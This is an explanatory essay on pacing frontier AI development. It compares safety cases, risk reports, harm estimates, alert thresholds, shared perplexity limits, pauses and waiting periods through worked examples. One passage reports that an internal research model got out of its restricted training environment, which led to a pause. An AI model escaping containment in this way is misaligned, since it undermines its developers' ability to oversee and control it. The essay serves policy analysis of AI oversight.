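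In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) compares relying on safety cases to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows where the edge is may find that the brakes are weaker than expected. He also points out that a company with poor security could have its research ideas stolen even if it deploys nothing dangerous. Requiring a safety case before training, as OpenAI proposes, would mean braking earlier, but the ideas could still leak.

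Westover's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. If he is right, a strict assessor would have to reject every such case, while an assessor under pressure might approve a weak one and make the company look safer than it is. So for the most capable models, safety cases are currently more useful for showing why a developer should wait than for justifying going ahead.

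### Risk Reports and outside review

Anthropic's Risk Reports cover the company's models together. Each report sets out the main threats, the evidence about what the models can do and tend to do, the safeguards, and the risk that remains. It must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, make the final decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

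When Anthropic holds a full outside review, the reviewers see a nearly complete version of the report and have 30 days to comment publicly. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there. But they receive the report at about the same time as the board, after the executives have approved it. They can criticise a decision but can't block it. Anthropic says it will try to move the outside review ahead of the board's.

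Williams and Freund assessed the February 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post on the blog of GovAI, which researches AI governance. Their first reaction was rather negative. They thought that dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that a report in which Anthropic admitted high risk would attract less attention than a pause. They also objected that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress, and guarantees outside review only under narrow conditions.

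They became more positive after studying it more closely, partly because the reports cover internal models and explain why the company decided to proceed. No other frontier developer was doing this in a structured way. They also doubted that Anthropic would ever have kept its old commitment, which had an escape clause in case competitors didn't adopt similar safeguards. Still, they thought Anthropic could have promised more without much burden, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before it deployed models above a certain capability.

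The trust's new power to request reviews partly addresses the complaint about self-assessment. Embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees, could address it further. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic, which he runs, has begun working with them. Embedded evaluators also help when progress is fast, because someone inside the company can notice a new use of a model in the week it starts, while a reviewer who relies on scheduled reports may not learn of it for months.

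### Estimating the harm itself

A developer could also skip the capability tiers and estimate the probability and size of the harm. Probabilistic risk assessment, which Wisakanto and colleagues have adapted for AI, divides a route to disaster into steps and estimates each one.

Suppose 20 groups a year try to use a model in an attack, and 10% of them get past its safeguards. For those groups, the model raises the chance of success by two percentage points, and a successful attack kills 1,000 people. The model then adds 40 expected deaths a year (20 × 0.1 × 0.02 × 1,000). If the developer had set a limit of 100 expected deaths a year, it could release the model. It could also estimate the benefit of a safeguard, such as a filter that halved the share of groups getting through and so saved 20 expected lives a year.

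This method accounts for changes in costs and defences that a capability tier misses. If lower running costs let each group make three attempts instead of one, the estimate would rise to about 120 and exceed the limit.

Nobody knows most of the inputs. If the number of groups, the share that get through and the effect of the model's help could each be off by a factor of three in either direction, the estimate could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 1,080 deaths a year. A developer that wanted to release its model could pick figures near the low end without saying anything provably false. Loss of control is even harder to estimate because there is no record of how often capable models acquire dangerous goals. For now, these estimates seem more useful for comparing safeguards than for deciding that a model is safe enough. Publishing them would at least let critics dispute specific numbers.

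### Alerts below the threshold

Alert thresholds like Google DeepMind's keep the tiers but give the developer time to prepare. When a model reaches an alert threshold, corporate governance bodies such as DeepMind's AGI Safety Council review and approve the response plan, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*.

Alerts work only if tests are frequent enough. According to the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's first framework required tests at least every time effective training computing doubled. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* preferred this to Anthropic's wider spacing. It cited research on in-context learning, the ability to learn a task from examples in a prompt, which emerged fully over a fivefold increase in computing. If a dangerous ability emerged over a threefold increase, tests at every doubling would always catch it partway, but with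 tests at every fourfold increase, it could emerge entirely between two tests.

Tests tied to growth instead of the calendar automatically become more frequent when progress speeds up. The developer still needs enough staff to run them and a measure of growth that includes gains from post-training and better tools.

### Limits shared between developers

One company's restraint may achieve little if its competitors carry on, so OpenAI has proposed limits that developers would adopt together. In September 2026 it called for common measurements and incident reporting. In November its chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by how well they predict text.

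Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 by the time its models began to solve open mathematics problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

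He proposes that developers agree not to cross a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow. The score doesn't depend on whether people or AI did the research, which helps in tracking self-improvement because nobody has to separate their contributions.

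Comparing scores between companies is difficult, however. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same document equally well, with a total loss of 1,040. If one divides the document into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600, their scores are 0.80 and 0.65. Only the second would be past Pachocki's 0.68 to 0.70 range. Developers could correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead, but they would also need to test on the same text, and OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own private code.

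A more serious problem is that perplexity measures only pretraining, the first and largest stage of text prediction. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although they were released almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and from models that reason at length. In Anthropic's reply of December 4, cofounder Jared Kaplan pointed out that GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. He warned that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

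In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. He studied 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released over 18 months. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on an Epoch AI capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. If the result applied to the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress (the 95% interval for the remaining speed is 35% to 75%). It might do less, because companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else. They could also game the score, since a model trained never to output the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be very capable.

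These objections count against using perplexity as the only limit, which Pachocki didn't propose. The measure is still useful for tracking one company's pretraining over time, and his essay has already made the industry more open. Anthropic published its own loss curve within two weeks. Developers don't yet have a score that also covers post-training and that outsiders can check.

### Pauses, delays and waiting periods

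Pacing means choosing how fast AI development proceeds and slowing it when institutions can't keep up. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes pacing from a pause, which stops progress altogether, but complains that nobody has defined how it would work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that risk prevention needed time to catch up with capabilities. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have since tried slowing down.

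OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026). This was separate from the break-in at Hugging Face and from the August pause. According to OpenAI, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. No capability threshold triggered this pause. A rule triggered by an incident can cover dangers nobody listed, but it takes effect only after something has gone wrong.

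Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment. No incident prompted the delay. Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), calls it very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is some evidence against the worry that Anthropic would never slow down after dropping its pause commitment, though Anthropic also chose how long to wait.

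The six-week delay may hardly change when dangerous AI arrives. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the delay into its model of how AI speeds up AI research, assuming that pretraining of the new model started late while other research and development continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that this postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although the group thinks the true figure is slightly higher. This makes sense if researchers can keep improving existing models and methods while they wait. But the estimate covers only lost time, and the delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic used it to make the model much harder to steal.

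As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving capabilities. Amodei suggests that a law could require 60 to 90 days at first. A waiting period targets self-improvement directly, because the newest model can't immediately help build its successor. The table shows how long such rules would postpone three milestones in the AI Futures Project's model.

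| Rule | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

The figures for superintelligence come from Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026). They explain that research would continue with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Their results don't independently confirm Lifland's, since both come from the same model. Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and his estimates for the longer wait assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei had hoped that pacing could add an extra year or two, which is much longer than any of the delays estimated here.

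Critics want far more. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the situation to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down slightly isn't enough and the driver has to stop. Amodei thinks a general pause is infeasible and would risk letting authoritarian states build the technology first. Lifland thinks the United States should pause and try to negotiate a slowdown with China, resuming only if that fails. Much of their disagreement is about whether such a deal is possible and how long it would take to make AI safe, and a better waiting rule wouldn't settle either question.

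*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. Companies would disclose how they use their chips, and independent auditors would check the disclosures. In one example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its computing to 19% and uses more for serving customers and for safety research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Auditors wouldn't have to judge how dangerous any model was, but they would have to decide what counts as capabilities research. For example, a project to make a model follow instructions more reliably could count as safety work and still produce a better research agent.

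### Why keep the tiers?

The best reason to keep tiers is that fixed rules are easier to enforce than flexible arguments. To reject a safety case, an outsider has to find the flaw in a long technical argument, often without seeing the confidential evidence. The company also has more staff and information than the outsider, and it loses money with every month of delay.

A developer that can keep submitting new safety cases can eventually get an unsound one approved. Suppose a company submits ten unsound cases over several years, and each has an independent 10% chance of approval. The chance that at least one is approved is 65%. Faster development makes this worse, since assessors have to judge more cases in less time.

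Tiers have their own incentive problem, as Williams and Freund explain. A company has a reason not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold if doing so means an expensive upgrade or a pause. Companies can also rewrite their tiers, but critics can see that change, whereas gradually lowering the standard for a strong argument may leave no obvious trace.

The methods can work together. Anthropic's old policy required an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. The tier determined when the company had to make its case, and the case could address that particular model. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026, though its Risk Reports may include similar analysis. Under a stricter version, the company would have to keep the model out of use unless independent assessors had accepted the case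 by a set date.

### A model that improves between reviews

Suppose a developer reviews its models on January 1 and July 1. In January, its best research agent scores 50 on a capability index, and the threshold for stronger safeguards is 80. The developer already uses the agent internally. Better post-training then raises the score steadily to 100 by July 1. The scores on the first of each month are 50, 56, 63, 71, 79, 89 and 100, so the agent crosses the threshold in early May.

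The table shows what each method would require, with invented limits. Where a method needs up-to-date scores, the developer tests the agent monthly.

| Method | When it first applies | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold checked only at reviews | July 1 | Add safeguards, about eight weeks late |
| Alert at a score of 60 | March 1 | Prepare safeguards, with about two months left |
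| Safety case that holds up to a score of 70 | April 1 | Make a new case or restrict the agent |
| Risk Report every six months, plus a 30-day rule | July 1, or sooner if the developer notices a much greater risk | Publish an analysis |
| Limit of 100 expected deaths a year | May 1 or never, depending on the estimate | Reduce the risk |
| Shared limit on perplexity | Never | Nothing, because pretraining hasn't changed |
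| 60-day wait for every new version | February 1 | Keep each version out of capabilities research for 60 days |

Under the 30-day rule, if the developer concludes on June 1 that the agent poses a much greater risk, its analysis is due on July 1, the same day as the next report. If it reaches that conclusion on April 1, the analysis is due on May 1, so the public learns of the risk two months before the next report.

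The harm estimate depends on how expected deaths rise with the score, which nobody has tested. If they start at 40 a year and rise in proportion to the score, they reach only 80 by July and the limit of 100 never applies. If they instead quadruple each time the score doubles, they pass the limit by May 1.

With the 60-day wait, the developer's researchers would be using the March version on May 1, with a score of 63 instead of 79. The agent would then improve more slowly, and all the later dates in this example would come later. But the wait has to cover every version. Under a rule that covered only newly trained models, the developer could use each improvement immediately, because each version is the same model with more post-training.

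A sudden jump would change the order. If a new model with a score of 100 finished training on March 10, the next monthly test, on April 1, would show that it had passed the alert, the limit of the safety case and the threshold all at once. A 60-day wait would keep the model out of capabilities research until May 9, leaving the developer more than five weeks to respond. A 14-day wait would end on March 24, a week before the test, so the developer would also need a rule requiring it to test each new model before using it.
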